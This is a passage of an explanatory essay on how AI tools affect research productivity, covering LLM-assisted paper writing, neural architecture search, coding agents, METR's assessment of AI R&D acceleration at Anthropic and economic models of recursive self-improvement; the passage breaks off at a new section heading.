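Language models have made one step of research, writing the paper, much easier. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million papers posted online before peer review. They used word patterns to identify scientists who had begun writing with a language model. These scientists then posted 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on field and background. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write English as a second language. This suggests that the labour of writing had kept some good research from being posted.

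The software probably accounts for only part of the increase. A scientist who posts many papers has more chances to be identified as a user, much as productive engineers were more likely to be counted as newcomers to motion sensing after the Kinect's launch.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good prose had become a less reliable sign of good research. Papers with more complex language were more likely to reach a journal if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Editors and referees have therefore lost a rough test for deciding what to read closely, just as they have more to read. But scientists who used language models also cited more books and more recent, less famous papers, which should work against the entrenchment that Chu and Evans describe.

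Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied AI tools of all kinds, including those older than language models. Across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years sooner. Much of this gap may have existed anyway, because ambitious scientists with money and good data are more likely to adopt AI. The studies of single tools that adjusted for these differences found much smaller gains.

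In equal-sized groups of papers, the topics of research that used AI were spread about 5 percent less widely than those of other research. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same paper done without AI. Hao and colleagues think scientists with AI tools concentrate on subjects that already have plenty of data. The 5 percent difference is modest, and some of it may be temporary if researchers start with the easiest data and then collect more.

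*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, especially when researchers adapt a method to their field instead of just applying it. These results are compatible with the narrowing of research topics, because a hundred chemists could each publish an unusual combination of ideas about the same well-studied group of molecules.

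Language models may be too new to have changed the content of research much. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) states this conclusion in its title, based on an analysis of about 2.5 million papers in five disciplines between 2015 and 2025.

### Three explanations

The explanation economists discuss most is that problems grew harder. Bloom and colleagues estimate how quickly they did so by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth rate. For chips this is 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2, and for the US economy it is about 3.4. By these estimates, each doubling of the number of transistors cut research productivity by 13 percent, while doubling the efficiency of the whole economy would cut it by about 90 percent. Productivity in chip research fell so much because the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times. But this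 calculation assumes that rising difficulty caused the whole decline, so it cannot be used as evidence for that explanation.

Inventors now obtain their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, which is some separate evidence that they have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. Park and colleagues doubt that disruptiveness fell because fields ran out of easy problems, since it fell at a similar pace in very different fields and it seems unlikely that they all ran out at once. But a fault in the index would also produce similar declines everywhere, so their argument is weak until the dispute over missing references is settled.

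Others blame incentives, since universities and funders often reward scientists for the number of papers they publish. Jérôme Lamy, a historian at the French research agency CNRS, told AFP that this forces academics to slice up their work. If scientists split each finding into three papers, the number of papers triples and the average paper contributes a third as much, but the number of real advances stays the same. That fits the steady number of highly disruptive papers. It does not explain the figures for chips and corn, because Bloom and colleagues measured transistors and harvests, and companies have little reason to pay for useless papers.

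Cheap execution may also lead scientists to use less judgment. A scientist who can run 100 experiments for the price of one has less reason to think hard about which one to run, and colleagues then have 100 sets of results to interpret. Scientists also become willing to pursue a mediocre project when it takes a week instead of two years. The finding that polished prose no longer indicates good research is a small example, since AI made papers easier to write but no easier to judge. The evidence for laboratory work comes mainly from individual cases such as the A-Lab.

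All three causes could be at work together, but better data could help separate them:

| Evidence | If problems grew harder | If incentives reward volume | If cheap execution crowds out judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder judges scientists only on their best three papers | Little change | Fewer and better papers | Little change |
| A tool becomes cheap in one field but not in a similar one | No extra fall in productivity | A jump in papers, with few extra advances | Worse choice of projects, and perhaps fewer advances |
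| Modern researchers attempt an old problem without knowing the answer | They solve it faster than people did at the time | They solve it faster if they have no need to publish | They try more things but may take no less time |

Researchers would also need a measure of importance that does not depend on citations. They could ask experts to compare pairs of discoveries from different decades, although experts may favour older work because they have had longer to see its consequences. Laboratory records would help too if they showed how many candidates scientists made, how many they tested properly and how long they spent choosing.

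### Why the overall trend cannot settle the case for or against automation

Research productivity in the US economy was already falling before laboratories had robots or cheap computers, so automation did not start the decline. Its later effect is harder to judge. According to Bloom and colleagues, productivity fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by a factor of only 1.7 after the 1980s. The decline therefore slowed as computers became common, which could be due to the computers or to slower growth in research spending.

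The measure of research effort adds to the confusion, because Bloom and colleagues count money spent on equipment as if it had paid for researchers. By this measure, a laboratory that replaces ten technicians with a robot that costs as much as their salaries has not changed its research effort. If it keeps the technicians and buys the robot as well, its effort rises, and its productivity falls unless its results rise at least as fast.

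A good tool can lower research productivity by drawing more people into a field. Suppose 100 researchers improve batteries by 2 percent a year, or 0.02 percent each. A new tool attracts 200 more researchers, and batteries now improve by 4 percent a year. The rate of progress has doubled, but each researcher contributes only 0.013 percent, a third less than before. Without the tool, the same 300 people might have managed only 3 percent.

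## Cheap experiments and coding agents in AI research

AI researchers can write a program, run it and measure the result entirely on a computer, so their field should be one of the easiest to automate. About ten years ago, a team at Google automated one part of it, the design of neural networks, which are the layered programs behind modern AI. Coding agents now do a much larger share of the work, and in 2025 researchers began measuring how much faster AI is improving.

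### Neural architecture search

A neural network's *architecture* is its layout, which includes how many layers it has, what each layer calculates and how the layers connect. Training then sets the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its answers. Until about 2016, people chose the layout from experience and by trial and error. Zoph and Le (2017), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice:

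1. A small network called the controller proposes a layout, for example one whose first layer has 36 filters that each look at a square of three by three pixels.
2. The computer builds that network and trains it on labelled pictures.
3. It tests the network on pictures held back from training.
4. It adjusts the controller to make layouts like the successful ones more likely, and the loop starts again.

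Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks this way, using 800 graphics processors at once. Their group later reported that this took 28 days, which would be 61 years on a single processor. The best network misclassified 3.65 percent of the pictures in a standard test, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the best comparable network designed by people.

Zoph, Le and other colleagues soon cut the computation needed about a thousandfold by letting candidate networks share weights, so that each one did not need its own full training. But Li and Talwalkar (2019) found in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that picking layouts at random worked about as well as more sophisticated search methods. A random search that abandoned weak networks early did at least as well as a leading method on both of their tests, one with pictures and one with text. When they added shared weights,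 random search gave the best result of any architecture search so far on the text test.

Random search did so well largely because people had already done the difficult part of restricting the search to components known to work, so most layouts were fairly good and few were much better than the rest. Testing networks with shared weights took less compute but was also less accurate. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* that networks with shared weights ranked very differently from the same networks trained separately.

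Architecture search produced useful networks. Researchers built the EfficientNet family, widely used for recognising images, by enlarging a small network that a search had found, and engineers used similar searches to fit networks onto phones. Another search found that squaring the output of a common component helps language models learn faster. But in 2017, while searches were trying new combinations of older parts, people designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models.

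### Company figures on code and experiments

Coding agents can rewrite any part of a program, so they are not limited to a list of components. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

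Some of the additional code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been well worth making, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so it did not save that much work.

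Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report that February and criticised its small sample, wording and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

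OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices by mid-August, and a tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew significantly over that time, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

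An agent workday is eight hours of running time, which can produce much more or much less useful work than a person does in a day. Agents still need supervision. Of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

In September Anthropic published a measure closer to research itself. The company said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

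All these numbers come from companies that sell coding agents. The companies have published many of the caveats themselves, but outsiders cannot check the records.

### From code to released software

In the best-known independent experiment, AI slowed programmers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). For each of 246 tasks, they randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use it, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

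The result is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker. The experiment has also become difficult to repeat. *Does AI speed up research*, by futureecon and Iyer, notes that when METR tried with newer tools, more people dropped out because they did not want to give up AI. If the people who benefit most refuse to take part, the experiment will understate the benefit. The gap between what the first group believed and what they did is still a good reason to distrust the company surveys.

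Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. At the largest figure, coding activity per release would have risen to about 2.15 times its earlier level (2.8 divided by 1.3).

Much of the new code probably went into things that users did not need, or waited for somebody to test it and decide whether to release it. Each release might instead contain more improvements than before, so that the count of releases understates the gain. But then more people would probably download the software, unless they were slow to notice the improvements.

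### Agents on problems with a score

Agents do best in AI research when a computer can score each attempt quickly. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used an agent to improve a program that trains a small language model, in a project called autoresearch. The agent repeatedly changed the program, trained the model for about five minutes and kept the change if the model predicted text better. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tried about 700 changes in roughly two days and found about 20 that worked. Together, those changes reduced the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by about 11 percent.

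Each change the agent kept gave an average gain of about half a percent. The training runs alone would take 58 hours on one processor, so the agent spent nearly all the time waiting for results, and writing code twice as fast would have achieved little more.

With 700 attempts, some of the apparent improvements could also have been luck. If every change were useless but 3 percent looked like improvements by chance, the agent would have collected 21 of them. At least one kind of change was suspicious because it altered the random numbers that training starts with. But Karpathy found that the improvements added up and also helped a separate language-model project of his, which luck would not have done. He had not found them when tuning the program by hand, though he said they were not novel, ground-breaking research.

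A public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun allows a comparison with people. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and early 2026 they set 77 records and reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, an average cut of about 4.4 percent per record. Four recent records credit help from AI systems. These are two of them beside two earlier improvements by people:

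| Improvement | Found by | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new way of adjusting the weights | People | 21% |
| Connections between distant layers, an idea from image analysis | People | 8% |
| Faster library functions in place of slow loops | People with AI | About 1.2% |
| Two processor operations combined into one | People with AI | About 0.9% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because Muon arrived in October 2024, when training still took more than half an hour and larger savings were easier to find. Many of the human records did not involve deep ideas either. One cut the training time by 8 percent by updating standard software, and another cut it by 32 percent by combining known techniques, including the squared component that architecture search had found. Still, developers have since used Muon to train models with hundreds of billions of weights, and the AI entries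 have produced nothing comparable.

Agents have done better at making existing calculations run faster. One AI system sped up part of AlphaFold's calculations by more than 15 percent over the best human-written version, and AlphaEvolve sped up an important step in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent. A computer can check that the new code gives the right answers and time how long it takes, so these results are almost as easy to verify as those of the mathematical searches.

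Agents have improved quickly on Anthropic's own test of this skill. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to speed up the program. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, though, so these results are weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train its real models.

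### Open-ended research

In a more ambitious project, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open question about AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic scored them by how much of the gap they closed between a floor, the weaker model's own performance, and a ceiling, the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers:

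share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent. If the floor were 60 percent correct answers and the ceiling 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 percent and the agents 79.4.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, compared with perhaps 80 for the two people. But the agents' computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so they would still have been good value. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to the models that Anthropic sells, so success on the small models was an imperfect guide to what the company needed.

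Agents did worse when no scoring rule existed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves but failed at the research. The people who wrote the two papers rejected both results, and a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. These judges may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample, but they knew the questions better than anyone.

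Anthropic has tried to measure judgment separately. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026.

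The researcher had chosen badly at those moments. At 127 others, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the April model would win about 42 percent overall. The improvement between November and April is more informative than either number, because the models were tested on the same moments.

### Overall acceleration at Anthropic

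These results all concern parts of the research process, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the whole process. The company reaches that threshold when it sees or expects progress in its models' abilities at twice the usual rate, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because the policy measures how fast the models improve.

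Through the summer and early autumn of 2026, Anthropic did not claim a sustained doubling. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In September, the report that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5, and the one for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at about 1.7, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

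From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, and compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly rise since October 2025 / yearly rise before October 2025

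The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports an estimate of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that Anthropic's computing power for training had not started growing any faster than before. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR thought a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers, and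 little came from agents working alone.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises several reasons METR gives for caution. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and agents may be improving faster at those than at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were a quarter faster than the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration would be 1.5 instead of 1.9.

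Readers also have to take much of the argument on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in comments reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, states more generally that nearly all evidence on the automation of AI research depends on what companies choose to release.

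Anthropic changed its position five days after METR's report, saying in a document for investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic does not name the future models in the document or say how much acceleration it expects from them. A day before this statement, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

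Others think Anthropic passed the threshold earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached that view from METR's public report. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the evidence removed from that report. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed the threshold. METR calculates that the figures in the private version of the August report imply an acceleration of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not yet passed the threshold.

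A roughly twofold acceleration is large compared with the earlier cases, and AI is probably responsible for much of it, but it is far smaller than the increase in code.

### Why code has grown faster than progress

A team that spends half its time writing code can finish at most twice as many projects, even if agents reduce coding time to zero. If each project still needs the same amount of code, the team also writes at most twice as much code.

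Anthropic's engineers add eight times as much code as before. On these assumptions, they must be writing at least four times as much code for each project. A version of this argument appears in an online discussion of an article by Kwa of METR, who tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for research. He presents his conclusion as his own opinion and says that some colleagues disagree. The result depends heavily on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a team that writes better tests may need less time to interpret its results, and would then gain more than in the simple calculation.

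The same reasoning can reconcile the survey answers with METR's estimate. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, doing 52 percent of the work 12 times as fast would make the whole 1.9 times as fast. So the employees could be right about the tasks they had in mind even though Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast. They could also be wrong, like the programmers in METR's experiment. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence.

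Work has piled up at the steps that remain slow. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck and its staff now produce many more ideas and tools than it can pursue. The company has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. The extra ideas may also be less promising. A team that could test five ideas a month presumably chose its best five, so if it now tests ten, the other five are ones it would previously have rejected.

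Finally, some of the extra work may be needed just to maintain the old pace. Chip companies needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up Moore's law, and AI research may likewise get harder as the models improve. Anthropic's August report described its models as a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. If progress would otherwise have slowed, a comparison with the past understates AI's contribution.

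### What time lags could hide

A company can measure its code the day it is written, but it learns how good its next model is only after training and testing it. Suppose research becomes twice as fast at the start of January, and each discovery takes four months to affect a model's test scores. Scores keep improving at the old pace until May. The 12 months ending in August therefore include eight months at the old pace and four at the new one, so average progress over that year is only 1.33 times the old rate.

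Delays in releasing models hide even more from the public. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku report because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, someone looking only at the released models could argue that there was one jump, with the Mythos models, and otherwise no change in pace.

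In its first filing for investors, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

The delay can also make AI look more useful than it is. Agents may add code that works today but that people will struggle to understand or change next year. In late 2025, many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than their own, and any work to repair it would come later than the gain from writing it quickly. If new agents mostly bring one-time gains, as in the apple-picking model, progress measured soon after a strong new model is released will look faster than the progress that follows.

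A more direct measure of progress could shorten the delay. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' *perplexity* had improved during the first stage of training, and that it called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers can measure it while a model is still training, but it leaves out whatever the model learns in later stages.

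## Whether AI research resembles the cases where discovery sped up

METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. Forecasts range from a modest further speedup to progress tens of times as fast. The record of other sciences supports different forecasts depending on which science AI research most resembles.

| Field | What became cheap | How well the quick test predicts the final result | Wait for the final result | Who chooses the question |
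|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug screening | A stage with about 5% of a drug's cost | Often poorly | 10 to 15 years | Company scientists |
| Genetic association studies | Most of the work of finding an association, little of explaining it | Very well in large samples | Until geneticists test a second group of people | Geneticists |
| Mathematical search and proof | Nearly everything after somebody states the problem | Exactly | Seconds to weeks | Mostly mathematicians |
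| AI research | Coding, whose share of the work is uncertain | Very well for faster code, less well for new training methods | Minutes for a small model, months for a large one | Mostly people |

Making code run faster resembles mathematical search, but developing a new training method is more like developing a drug. Testing the method on a small model takes little compute but gives only weak evidence of how it will affect a large one.

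AI companies get their final results much sooner than drug companies. A company that trains several large models a year can regularly check whether its small tests predicted the large models' results, and drop the tests that didn't. A drug company may wait 15 years to learn whether its tests in mice identified a compound that works in people.

### From small training runs to large ones

AI developers try most ideas on small models because they can't afford many full-size training runs. Some changes improve small models but not larger ones, and a few make larger models worse. Other ideas are hard to test on small models. For example, a model as weak as GPT-2 may be unable to learn to use software tools, so a good method for teaching tool use would look worthless on it.

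Suppose a company sets aside enough compute for one full-size run. It could instead test 1,000 ideas at a thousandth of full size, or 100 ideas at a hundredth. If results at a thousandth of full size correlate at 0.4 with full-size results, the top scorer among the 1,000 ideas will on average be 1.3 standard deviations better than a typical idea at full size. If the correlation at a hundredth is 0.6, the top scorer among the 100 will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better. With these invented correlations, the company does better with fewer, larger experiments, and it gains little from agents that could code another 100,000 ideas.

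The evidence on real improvements is mixed. The training method Muon worked on very large models as well as small ones, but the supervision method that Anthropic's agents devised did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Past progress in algorithms also seems to have depended on growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly better algorithms reduced the compute needed for the first stage of training (discussed in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). They found an annual improvement of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which would compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold over five years.

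Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. If AI research worked like this, even a brilliant automated researcher would soon run out of useful things to do on a fixed set of chips.

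A more hopeful explanation for the pattern is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If their compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without more compute.

### The slow-corporation argument

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, argue for a large acceleration by comparing three imaginary companies. All three have the same total compute, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year, but very different staff.

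| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a company that hired quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

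Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp improves the staff at least as much as moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about 20-fold.

Many people find it obvious that SlowCorp would struggle but doubt that AutomatedCorp would do much better than NormalCorp. To believe both, they need to explain why today's researchers happen to be just fast and numerous enough that more speed and more colleagues would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have the same amount of compute. The aliens could use the same reasoning to conclude that researchers as fast as humans would hardly help them.

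Greenblatt and Lifland also consider why losing staff might hurt more than gaining staff helps. Each additional worker usually adds less than the one before, so they made SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. They admit a week is an awkwardly short time for people to get anything done.

A harder objection is that companies may already have a sensible balance of staff and chips. A wheat farm that loses 99 percent of its water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water would add little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much for AI, because the compute used in research grew more than 10 million-fold in about 12 years and researchers kept finding uses for it. But those researchers had the whole period to adapt. The largest models also grew over that time, so the number of full-size experiments a company could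 run did not rise with its compute.

The comparison is useful for exposing inconsistent beliefs, but the 10-fold and 20-fold figures are guesses. The argument also starts from AI that already matches the best human researchers at everything, so it does not help predict when such AI will exist.

### How far more labour can stretch the same compute

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that can partly replace each other. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

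speed of progress = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is the combined labour of people and AI. Both equal 1 today, and each has a weight of 0.5, so they count equally. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because it assumes that ρ is the same whatever the mix of inputs.

If ρ is negative, progress needs both inputs, and a fixed amount of either sets a ceiling. Take ρ = −0.2 and keep compute at 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the sum in the brackets falls from 1 towards 0.5. Since 1/ρ is −5, the speed of progress approaches

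0.5^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32

Even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could therefore speed up progress only about 30 times. The ceiling depends strongly on ρ:

| Labour compared with today | ρ close to 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

According to Davidson, estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100. One estimate for American manufacturing is close to −0.4.

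He thinks these estimates overstate how much compute limits research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers, not more intelligent ones. A better researcher can design more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and learn from smaller runs, using the same chips. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

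Better algorithms also allow more experiments. If a company finds a way to train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips.

Sceptics reply that only near-full-size experiments matter, and that a company can't run more of them if it spends the savings on making its full-size models larger. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run fell each year, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is strong evidence against the strictest version of the objection. It does not rule out a weaker version, because the number of researchers also grew, which may have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

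Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 and that compute would not slow the early stages of an acceleration much. But by the formula, a thousandfold rise in labour would speed up progress by a factor of 32 if ρ were close to 0 and only 10 if it were −0.2, so the difference matters fairly early. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone will have the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

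### Why two estimates from the same data disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research, using data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher.

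Whitfill and Wu report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which companies increase compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. Fixed compute sets a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1. Davidson's ρ of −0.2 corresponds to a σ of 0.83.

When they counted raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes the two excellent substitutes. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

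The same history can support opposite conclusions. For example, suppose the price of compute falls by 90% relative to wages, a company buys 100 times as much compute per researcher, and its largest model takes 1,000 times as much compute to train.

| | Counting raw compute | Counting full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100-fold |
| Amount per researcher | Rises 100-fold | Falls to a tenth |
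| σ | 2 | 0.5 |

If the input is raw compute, its price fell tenfold and the company bought 100 times as much, which is a strong response. If the input is full-size experiments, their price rose 100-fold and the company still ran a tenth as many, which suggests that its researchers could not easily do without them. The dispute over substitution therefore depends on whether results from small runs carry over to large ones. If they don't, the right column is closer to the truth.

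The data are too weak to settle the question, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments each company could run, which their second calculation was supposed to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much research and development compute on experiments as on final training runs. They suggest that AI companies could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster their team would move with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

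### Limits on parallel work

A company with a million AI researchers also needs a million useful things for them to do at once. Most economic models of AI research assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, argues that this assumption can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need time to make changes, test them and learn from the results.

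AI experiments have the same problem. If an improvement takes ten week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, it will take ten weeks no matter how many agents the company runs. More chips would let the company pursue several improvements at once, but only faster chips or better methods would shorten the ten weeks.

Agents also duplicate one another's work, because copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But agents can share code and experiment records immediately and don't need years of training, so replacing people with agents could produce a large one-time increase in how many can work together. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a team of 10,000 agents can succeed, but not how much longer 1,000 would have taken.

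In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly companies get better at dividing and coordinating research. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress can keep accelerating as in the usual models. If they improve somewhat more slowly, it still accelerates, but over a longer time. If they improve more slowly still, automation raises the pace of progress once, after which it stays roughly constant.

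Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and deadline. Trammell suggests speeding up the training of nanoGPT as the problem. The experiment would show how many agents can work on the problem before additional agents mostly repeat the others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

### Whether AI can choose the experiments

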